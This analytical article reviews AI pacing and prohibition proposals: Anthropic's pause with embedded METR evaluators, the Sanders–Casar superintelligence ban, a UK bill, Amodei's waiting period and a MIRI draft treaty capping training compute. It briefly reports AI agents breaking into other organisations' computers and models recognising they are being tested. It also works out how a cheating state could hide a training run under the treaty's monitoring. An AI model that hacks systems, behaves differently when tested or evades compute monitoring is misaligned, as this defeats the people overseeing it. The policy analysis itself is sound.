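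Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic could take the first alone, but the second required coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third required coordination between governments. Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman told an interviewer that the hard part was slowing down without shutting out smaller competitors or appearing to collude with other leading companies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) backed Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

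### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic acted on its own to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI made a similar promise soon afterwards. Amodei presents this as the key to any agreement on pacing, because companies that promise to slow down need a way to know that the others are doing so. He compares it to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

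By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

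Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. METR also had to negotiate its terms. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

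METR's report on the pace of research shows how much redactions can matter, although the study began before the embedded evaluators arrived and McCandlish describes it as separate work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might show competitors how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's most important conclusions largely on trust.

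How far METR deserves that trust depends partly on money. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and free use of them for research. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially, and that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Still, unlike a bank, Anthropic chooses its own examiners.

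The team is also very small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He would rather have the six than nobody, but he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Mowshowitz also welcomes the arrangement, but thinks it falls somewhat short of the promised employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has secrets to protect. Six people may be enough to check a pause, since they mainly need to see whether a large training run is under way, but judging whether the company used the time well is a much bigger job.

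### Motives and scale

Many critics think the companies exaggerate danger for their own benefit. Strict rules cost a large company less than a small one, because it can afford more lawyers, and warning that models are dangerous may also advertise how powerful they are. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video company Argil, argued similarly in a reaction reprinted by Freedom Bunker that rules for frontier laboratories would let established companies write the terms and shut out new competitors. Altman concedes part of this. He considers many of the safety concerns justified but says that some people may, knowingly or not, be using real risks to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

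The timing of Anthropic's announcement adds to the suspicion. Amodei's essay was his first major piece of writing since the company listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day the essay appeared, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company serious harm, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

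Self-interest explains the call for common rules better than it explains a company's decision to pause alone. A leading company might profit from a rule that stops everyone, but it gains much less from holding back its own model while Google releases four. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and both companies now want shared standards so that careful developers do not fall behind. The companies may have mixed motives, but a pause can be useful whatever the reason for it, provided somebody outside can confirm that it happened.

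Other critics believe the companies but accuse them of doing too little. Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic wants others to match is badly inadequate, and that Anthropic speeds up everyone else by racing to stay ahead. In September, when he judged that Anthropic had a clear lead, he proposed that it release no new top-tier model until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up first. This would address the problem of lost ground, because Anthropic would give up only its lead. But the rule would cover only releases, so Anthropic could keep improving its models in private, as METR found it doing.

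Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say clearly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects that he would not. Amodei argues against a pause because of what authoritarian states would do meanwhile, the benefits of AI, and his belief that safe development is possible. Only the first reason would disappear if every country paused together.

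## National laws: bans on superintelligence and speed limits

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants, but a law could hold every developer in a country to the same rule, including those that would rather not stop. In October 2025 an open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted those words in a draft bill.

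Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the letter, and so did people who agree on very little else. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* names as signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Miotti founded ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban.

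The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 request set no time limit and applied to superintelligence, which did not yet exist. This probably made it easier to sign, because signatories did not have to agree on how to recognise a superintelligence, who would judge the scientific consensus, or what would happen to a company that carried on. Legislators who turned the idea into bills had to answer all three questions.

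### The American bill

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, drafted a bill to halt the building of AI data centres, a cause he shares with Bannon, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They introduced it in the Senate and the House later that month.

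The first clause bans anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Overthrowing the federal government would count as disempowerment. HK01's Chinese-language article *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the ban also covers owning or funding such a system. The ban is permanent, unlike the prohibition in the 2025 letter.

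The bill also bans systems with what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. This clause could matter sooner than the main ban. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on several versions of Claude have already broken into other organisations' computers, so on a literal reading those models already have a banned characteristic. Casar has said that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", which is consistent with the clause if companies may remove a dangerous ability and keep the model. The bill does provide for officials to supervise such removals, but it is unclear whether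 anyone can reliably remove the ability to deceive from a model.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the third part is a freeze on any system whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new department would adjust each year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read strictly, this would also stop a developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault.

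The freeze would end when the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The president appoints the department's secretary, so a president who disliked the law could end the freeze early by filling the posts with people who would write lenient rules. Neglecting the appointments, even out of hostility to the law, would prolong the freeze.

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet department, advised by a board of scientists. Companies would have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before release. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* also reports that companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, in effect a licence to operate, and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and premises.

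A company that broke the ban could lose its charter, and the government could dissolve the company, seize its assets and destroy its technology. Executives and others who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders says he modelled on the laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who made no decisions could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls for the same purpose.

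Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban has support from some of the people it would bind. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI also wants binding rules and praised the bill's sponsors, but it declined to endorse the ban and asked for something "more measured".

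### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI wrote it and also advised on the American bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A draft of the bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill does not mention exceeding human performance.

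Most of the draft deals with what comes before a superintelligence, in three groups:

- Resources, meaning above all computing power. Large providers would keep a register of customers, and every provider would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to break the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.
- Skills. The draft names breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction.
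- Accelerants, of which the draft names one, automated AI research.

It would be a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Deliberately making a system materially better at one of the listed skills would count as helping to develop a superintelligence. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would order the destruction of the weights, code and equipment unless it needed them as evidence. Neither good intentions nor following the company's own safety policy would be a defence. Inspectors could test a system without letting the developer watch, and ministers could order a halt for up to six months at a time even if nobody had broken the law.

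The draft's rule on automated research applies only when an AI system sets or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, but that would be legal under the draft if a person approved the plan before each stage. An offence also requires a substantial part of the work to happen in Britain, although the draft covers people abroad who direct that work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the law would affect it more than its American competitors.

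Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual legislator proposed it without the government, and few such bills become law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers are "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for 13 November. The bill is unlikely to get much further without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

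### Knowing what is banned before it exists

Sobel had also tried to amend another bill to let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence differently. Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it more broadly than the bill they introduced.

| Text | A system is a superintelligence if it |
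|---|---|
| American summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so; or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| American bill, 23 September | Exceeds people across most domains; or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| British bill | Could seriously damage national security by making the human authorities ineffective |
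| British amendment | Can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability |

The American sponsors had good reason to tighten their wording. They published the first version on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, when people were already arguing about whether it was AGI. A definition that covered systems matching people at a broad range of tasks might have outlawed the model immediately.

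The later wording still requires somebody to decide what a domain is. Suppose a regulator tests a model in ten fields and it beats people in four. That is not most of them, so the model is legal. If a critic then argues that those four fields are broad and splits each in two, the model beats people in eight fields out of 14 and is banned, although it has not changed. The regulator also has to choose which people to compare it with, since a model can be better than the average adult at law and much worse than a good barrister. When Altman spoke to the UN Security Council in September, he asked for international standards for measuring AI capabilities, and a law that depends on comparing AI with people could hardly work without them. But such standards would settle these choices by convention and would not show that a permitted model was safe.

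Definitions based on danger avoid this problem but have a worse one, because no regulator can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity or defeat the British army. Regulators have to infer this from tests of lesser abilities, and the results may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

All of this assumes that there is a model to examine. Before training, a regulator has only the developer's plan, which covers how many chips the developer will use, for how long, and on what data. The regulator can use the plan to work out the training compute quite accurately. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them will reach the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The regulator can therefore tell in advance whether the freeze applies. It cannot calculate in the same way whether the model will be able to deceive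 people or write a computer virus. The previous model's results are a guide, but developers are sometimes surprised by their own systems, as OpenAI was in July.

The freeze is therefore much easier to enforce than the ban, but it targets the danger less precisely. It may cover large models that are harmless and miss smaller ones that become dangerous through later training or by imitating a stronger model. As methods improve, the secretary would also have to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally capable models, and each reduction would extend the freeze to more companies and universities.

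ControlAI's draft deals with the problem by banning steps towards superintelligence. This is a reasonable strategy, and the American policy on dangerous biology likewise covers research that carries a substantial risk of a forbidden result. But the listed skills are also commercially useful. A model that can break into software can also help people repair it, as with Mythos Preview, and an agent that runs a business well is getting better at acquiring money. Miotti says ControlAI's proposal for the United States would leave other AI development alone. The British draft would probably reach much further, because most new frontier models improve on at least one of the listed skills. The draft says precautions must be proportionate to the risk, so much would depend on the regulations ministers wrote.

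Even without predicting everything, a regulator could approve a plan, test the model at intervals during training, and order a stop if an alarming ability appeared. It could also refuse any project that the developer could not show to be safe. Such a regulator would turn away some harmless projects, but supporters of a ban think this is an acceptable loss. They would also argue that the law often punishes people for taking unreasonable risks without listing in advance every act that counts as one.

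### A speed limit

On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed a law that would slow AI development without forbidding any kind of system. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* sets out his five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
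3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A new model may not help to develop more advanced ones until a waiting period is over.
5. Companies must meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction under control. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but that models may be able to soon.

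The effect of a wait depends on what people do during it. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days of work, and all work on the next one stops during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days, so new generations arrive at 120/134 of the old rate, about 10% slower. Waits of 60 and 90 days slow the rate by 33% and 43%. In practice researchers would keep using the previous model, which the proposal allows. If they work at a fraction *f* of full speed during a wait of *w* days, the cycle takes 120 + (1 − *f*)*w* days.

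| Wait | All work stops | Work continues at half speed | Work continues at 90% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% slower | 6% slower | 1% slower |
| 60 days | 33% slower | 20% slower | 5% slower |
| 90 days | 43% slower | 27% slower | 7% slower |

The right-hand column is probably closest to present conditions, since people still do much of the research and the previous model is seldom much less capable than the new one. Companies can also use the wait to prepare data, build data centres or run safety tests they would have run anyway. On these assumptions, even the longest wait delays each generation by little more than a week.

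The rule would have more effect in the situation it is meant for, where models do nearly all the research and each is far better at it than the last. The previous model would then be a poor substitute, and the true figure would move towards the left-hand column. The wait is also a fixed number of days, so it would slow research more as generations got shorter. If AI cut the time for a generation to 30 days, a full stop of 90 days would slow the sequence by 75%. However fast the research became, there could be no more than about four generations a year.

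Legislators would need to define when a frontier model counts as new, because a company that trained one model continuously might argue that it had never finished. Defining a new model is easier than defining superintelligence, since legislators could use the amount of additional training or the results of agreed tests. A company that expected a long wait might also save up its improvements and make bigger jumps between models.

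Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law could specify a report that is hard to fake for a company determined to cheat. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, separate from its own scaling policy. He takes this as evidence that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and use another for real decisions. He also agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

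That same evening, Casar replied to Amodei that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that AI too powerful to control had to be banned. Miotti objected to pacing on the grounds that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat of extinction. This is right if nobody uses the extra time to learn how to control such a system, but too strong otherwise. It also doesn't account for the fifth principle, which Amodei proposed after Miotti wrote. If a company may not advance until it meets a safety threshold, and nobody can meet it, development stops. A sufficiently strict threshold would then work much like the prohibition in the 2025 letter, which also had conditions for lifting it. But the letter also required the public's consent, whereas under Amodei's plan a company that passed the safety test could go ahead without it.

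### The case against

The simplest objection to these bans and speed limits is that people would go without things they need. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his September essay mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is anywhere near right, every year of delay would do concrete harm, because a great many people would die of diseases that could have been cured.

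Supporters of a ban answer that medicine does not need superintelligence. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs from the AI that the bill would still allow. He may be right, but nobody knows how much of the benefit ordinary models can deliver. The freeze is harder to defend on these grounds than the ban, because it would also stop companies from improving large models that resemble the ones scientists already use. A short freeze would do little harm, but one that continued because a department was short of staff could do a lot without improving safety. The strongest reply is that Congress can repeal a ban that turns out to be unnecessary, although people will have lost the benefits of the years in between, whereas humanity may not get a second attempt if it loses control of a superintelligence. The strength of this argument depends on the probability of disaster, and informed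 people disagree enormously about that.

Another objection is that the American bill would let one cabinet department, led by a secretary the president chooses, decide which advanced systems may exist. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article, accepts that the dangers are real but warns that officials would use these decisions for political ends. It also cites the losses of the Postal Service and the railway company Amtrak to question Washington's competence, though it admits that they prove nothing about AI. The fear of political misuse is the better argument, and it should trouble the bill's supporters as much as its opponents. Sanders and Casar distrust Trump on AI, yet if their bill passed now, he would appoint the first secretary. Brivael Le Pogam, the critic who accused established companies of wanting to write the rules, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, which covers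 at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

Le Pogam's complaint about established companies applies more to some of these measures than to others. Charters and compulsory audits favour large firms, and a licence is worth more to its holder when few others can get one. But the freeze would affect large firms first, because they train the largest models. A start-up working below 10²⁵ operations could carry on and even catch up a little. The waiting period would also apply only to models that advance the frontier.

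Opponents also say that China would not stop. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The White House has sided with the opponents. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. He also said he would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. When American officials use the phrase, they may therefore mean AI in general rather than the systems that the bills would ban. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for releasing new models, although it includes some national security measures. Vice President J.D. Vance has sounded more cautious.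 Miotti quotes him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop."

A week after the UN speech, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It might expose bad practice that would otherwise stay hidden, which would be useful after a year in which companies took weeks to discover what their agents had done. But it does not limit what anyone may build, and a company can withdraw if it finds the accord inconvenient, as Anthropic did from its promise to pause.

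### Voters and votes

American public opinion is closer to the views of these bills' sponsors than to the president's. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Wording the poll questions differently might shift these figures by several points, but would hardly close the 65-point gap.

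These polls are still weak evidence of support for a ban. Someone can favour safety rules, or think that progress is too fast, without wanting to send an engineer to prison for 20 years. People also answer more freely when a question doesn't mention what they would have to give up. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the midterm elections of 3 November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of extinction. The exit poll also left out people who didn't vote.

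Those elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. In early December, the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill was still in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, and the Senate version was in the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda on the first day.

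The vote count is against her. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, and the Democrats will have 56 seats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the other four. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, where the Democrats have at least 259. So even if every Democrat voted for a ban, which is very unlikely, overriding a veto would still take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

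Less drastic bills have a better chance of passing. Two are bipartisan. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Wiblin expects the widest agreement on measures against China, such as stricter export controls and better protection for model weights. He suggests that Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they had secured the ones they have. Supporters could present such a law as protection against Chinese spies, but it would also be a long pause in training more powerful models if RAND is right that defending weights against the most capable states may take years.

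## A draft treaty to cap AI training

The Sanders and Casar bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The most detailed draft of such an agreement so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. It contains fifteen articles and explains the reasons and historical models for each. Scher and colleagues presented a shorter version with the same limits at a conference in 2026.

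The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would count chips, review training plans and adjust the limits as AI changed. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join, and the members would put pressure on those that stayed out.

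### The limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could test for that, the draft includes a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they meant to do. In practice, inspectors would be enforcing a numerical limit on training.

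| Training compute of a single run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance and shows inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

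The cap is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model, and the freeze in the American bill starts at ten times the cap. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a cap at which models built with 2025 methods seemed harmless, leaving some room for better methods. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, since otherwise the cap would gradually lose its effect.

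People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained above the cap by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, so nobody could recall them. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop developers from improving existing models much. The Technical Body could grant exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A final text would need to close a gap in the post-training rule. The limits apply to each run, but the definitions do not specify how to count several runs on the same model. If each run counted separately, a developer could split 10²³ operations of further training into eleven runs, each just under 10²², and report none of them.

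### Which chips, and where

The agreement measures computing capacity in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if fast connections joined them or if they worked on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and well-funded university laboratories but hardly any individuals.

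Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller groups of chips would move them into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would have 120 days to find, register and move its chips. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

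The schedule in the paper's appendix is slower than the deadline in the draft treaty. Under it, governments would monitor groups of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by the hundredth. Groups of 16 to 100 would take until the second year. The appendix is probably more realistic, and the delay would matter less than it seems, because a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips.

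New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Monitors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China has its own small supply chain, which it would have to open to the same checks.

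Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward for the island to sign a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) but accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar arrangement might work for chips.

### Checking what the chips do

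Inspectors would need to distinguish a data centre training a new model from one running an existing model, preferably without reading customers' private data. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. If operators had to connect groups of chips through slow links, a data centre could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) assessed this method and several others in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assumed that the cheater would be a government with plenty of money and skill.

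| Technique | How it works | How ready it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | People count the chips and make sure that none leave | Usable at once, if governments grant access |
| Slow links | The connections carry enough data for answers but not for training | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating declared work | The operator records every job, and checkers rerun a sample to see whether the records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, which would be hard to provide |
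| Measuring power use | Checkers infer the type of work from the electricity it consumes | Difficult if the operator disguises the work |
| Location signals | A chip replies to servers around the world, and the delays reveal roughly where it is | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
| Guard processors | A sealed processor beside the AI chip records or limits what it does | One version might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be added to existing chips |

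Most of the techniques they examined needed years of research, but they thought physical access could often make up for missing technology. A year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress on controls built into chips and expected good ones to take another two to five years. The agreement therefore relies on people at the site. If inspectors cannot establish what a data centre is doing, the centre must switch off its AI chips.

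This rule makes the agreement possible even with crude methods of checking compliance, but at first it could force an honest operator to shut down until somebody found a way to check its work. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably insist on that, but a government that wanted to cheat would most likely do it there.

### How many chips a cheat would need

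If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the calculation for the American bill, it performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year (about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds). A cheat with 79 undeclared chips could therefore reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in a year. The paper's own estimate is lower, at 32 H100s, because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster.

At 2025 prices these chips would cost between $1 million and $2.5 million. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 79 of them would use roughly 55 kilowatts, far too little to detect by satellite. The cheat could use five groups of 16 chips instead of a secret data centre, each small enough to own legally without monitoring. Using the groups together would be illegal, but an inspector who found one would see nothing wrong. Slow connections between the groups would make training less efficient, so the cheat might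 need more chips or more time.

Larger runs are much harder to hide. The table gives the number of chips needed for a one-year run, at the slower speed and at the paper's speed. The last column shows how hard a data centre of that size would be to find, in the authors' view.

| Size of the run | Chips at the slower speed | Chips at the paper's speed | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 32 | Probably quite difficult |
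| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 320 | Uncertain |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 3,200 | Uncertain to fairly easy |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 32,000 | Easy |

So the agreement could not reliably catch somebody who trained a model just above the cap, but it would have a good chance of catching a project a thousand times larger. This is acceptable as long as training a dangerous model takes far more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ and did not cause a catastrophe, which suggests the cap left some margin with the methods of that time. If better methods made 10²⁴ enough for a dangerous model, the authorities would have to find groups of a few dozen chips, and they probably could not.

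The most serious difficulty may be the chips that are already missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If the true number is 100,000 and investigators find 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 could still perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year at the slower speed, 13 times the cap. Satellites would be little help in finding so few chips, so investigators would depend on sales records, interviews and informers. The draft offers informers and their families asylum abroad, which could work because a secret project needs engineers, and some of them may fear what they are building.

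### What nuclear agreements can teach

Nuclear agreements show that rivals will sometimes accept checks that the Biological Weapons Convention never had. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles as they left. Under START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, the parties carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years and shared missile test data. The IAEA now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras.

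As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, these precedents show that governments can agree to such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. Inspectors can recognize a missile by looking at it, but a chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering a question. The test ban treaty of 1963 avoided a comparable problem by leaving out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. Negotiators who followed that example might monitor only groups of 1,000 chips or more. They would catch fewer violations, but could carry out the monitoring they promised.

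By the standard of MIRI's researchers, the treaty would also have to work better than the NPT. The NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. The world has lived with those failures, but the researchers believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

The draft is weakest on surprise inspections. If a member suspects a secret site, it can ask for a "challenge inspection", and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, and the council starts with only two members, China and the United States, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that approves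 inspections by majority vote.

The two-member council would be quicker and more acceptable to the two governments that matter most. A veto would also be some evidence of a violation, since an innocent country has less reason to use one, although it might do so to protect an unrelated military secret. Both powers would also keep using their own spies and satellites. Still, a majority vote is the better rule for finding out what is inside a building, and giving inspectors access to declared sites does not make up for the lack of one.

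### From diplomacy to force

A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty would first notify it, and the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the council could examine the evidence and approve an inspection. A violator might have to accept closer monitoring or give up chips. The next steps would be trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

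If these failed, or if there was no time for them, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians where practical, and not occupy territory. The other members would promise in advance not to treat a measured attack as an act of aggression.

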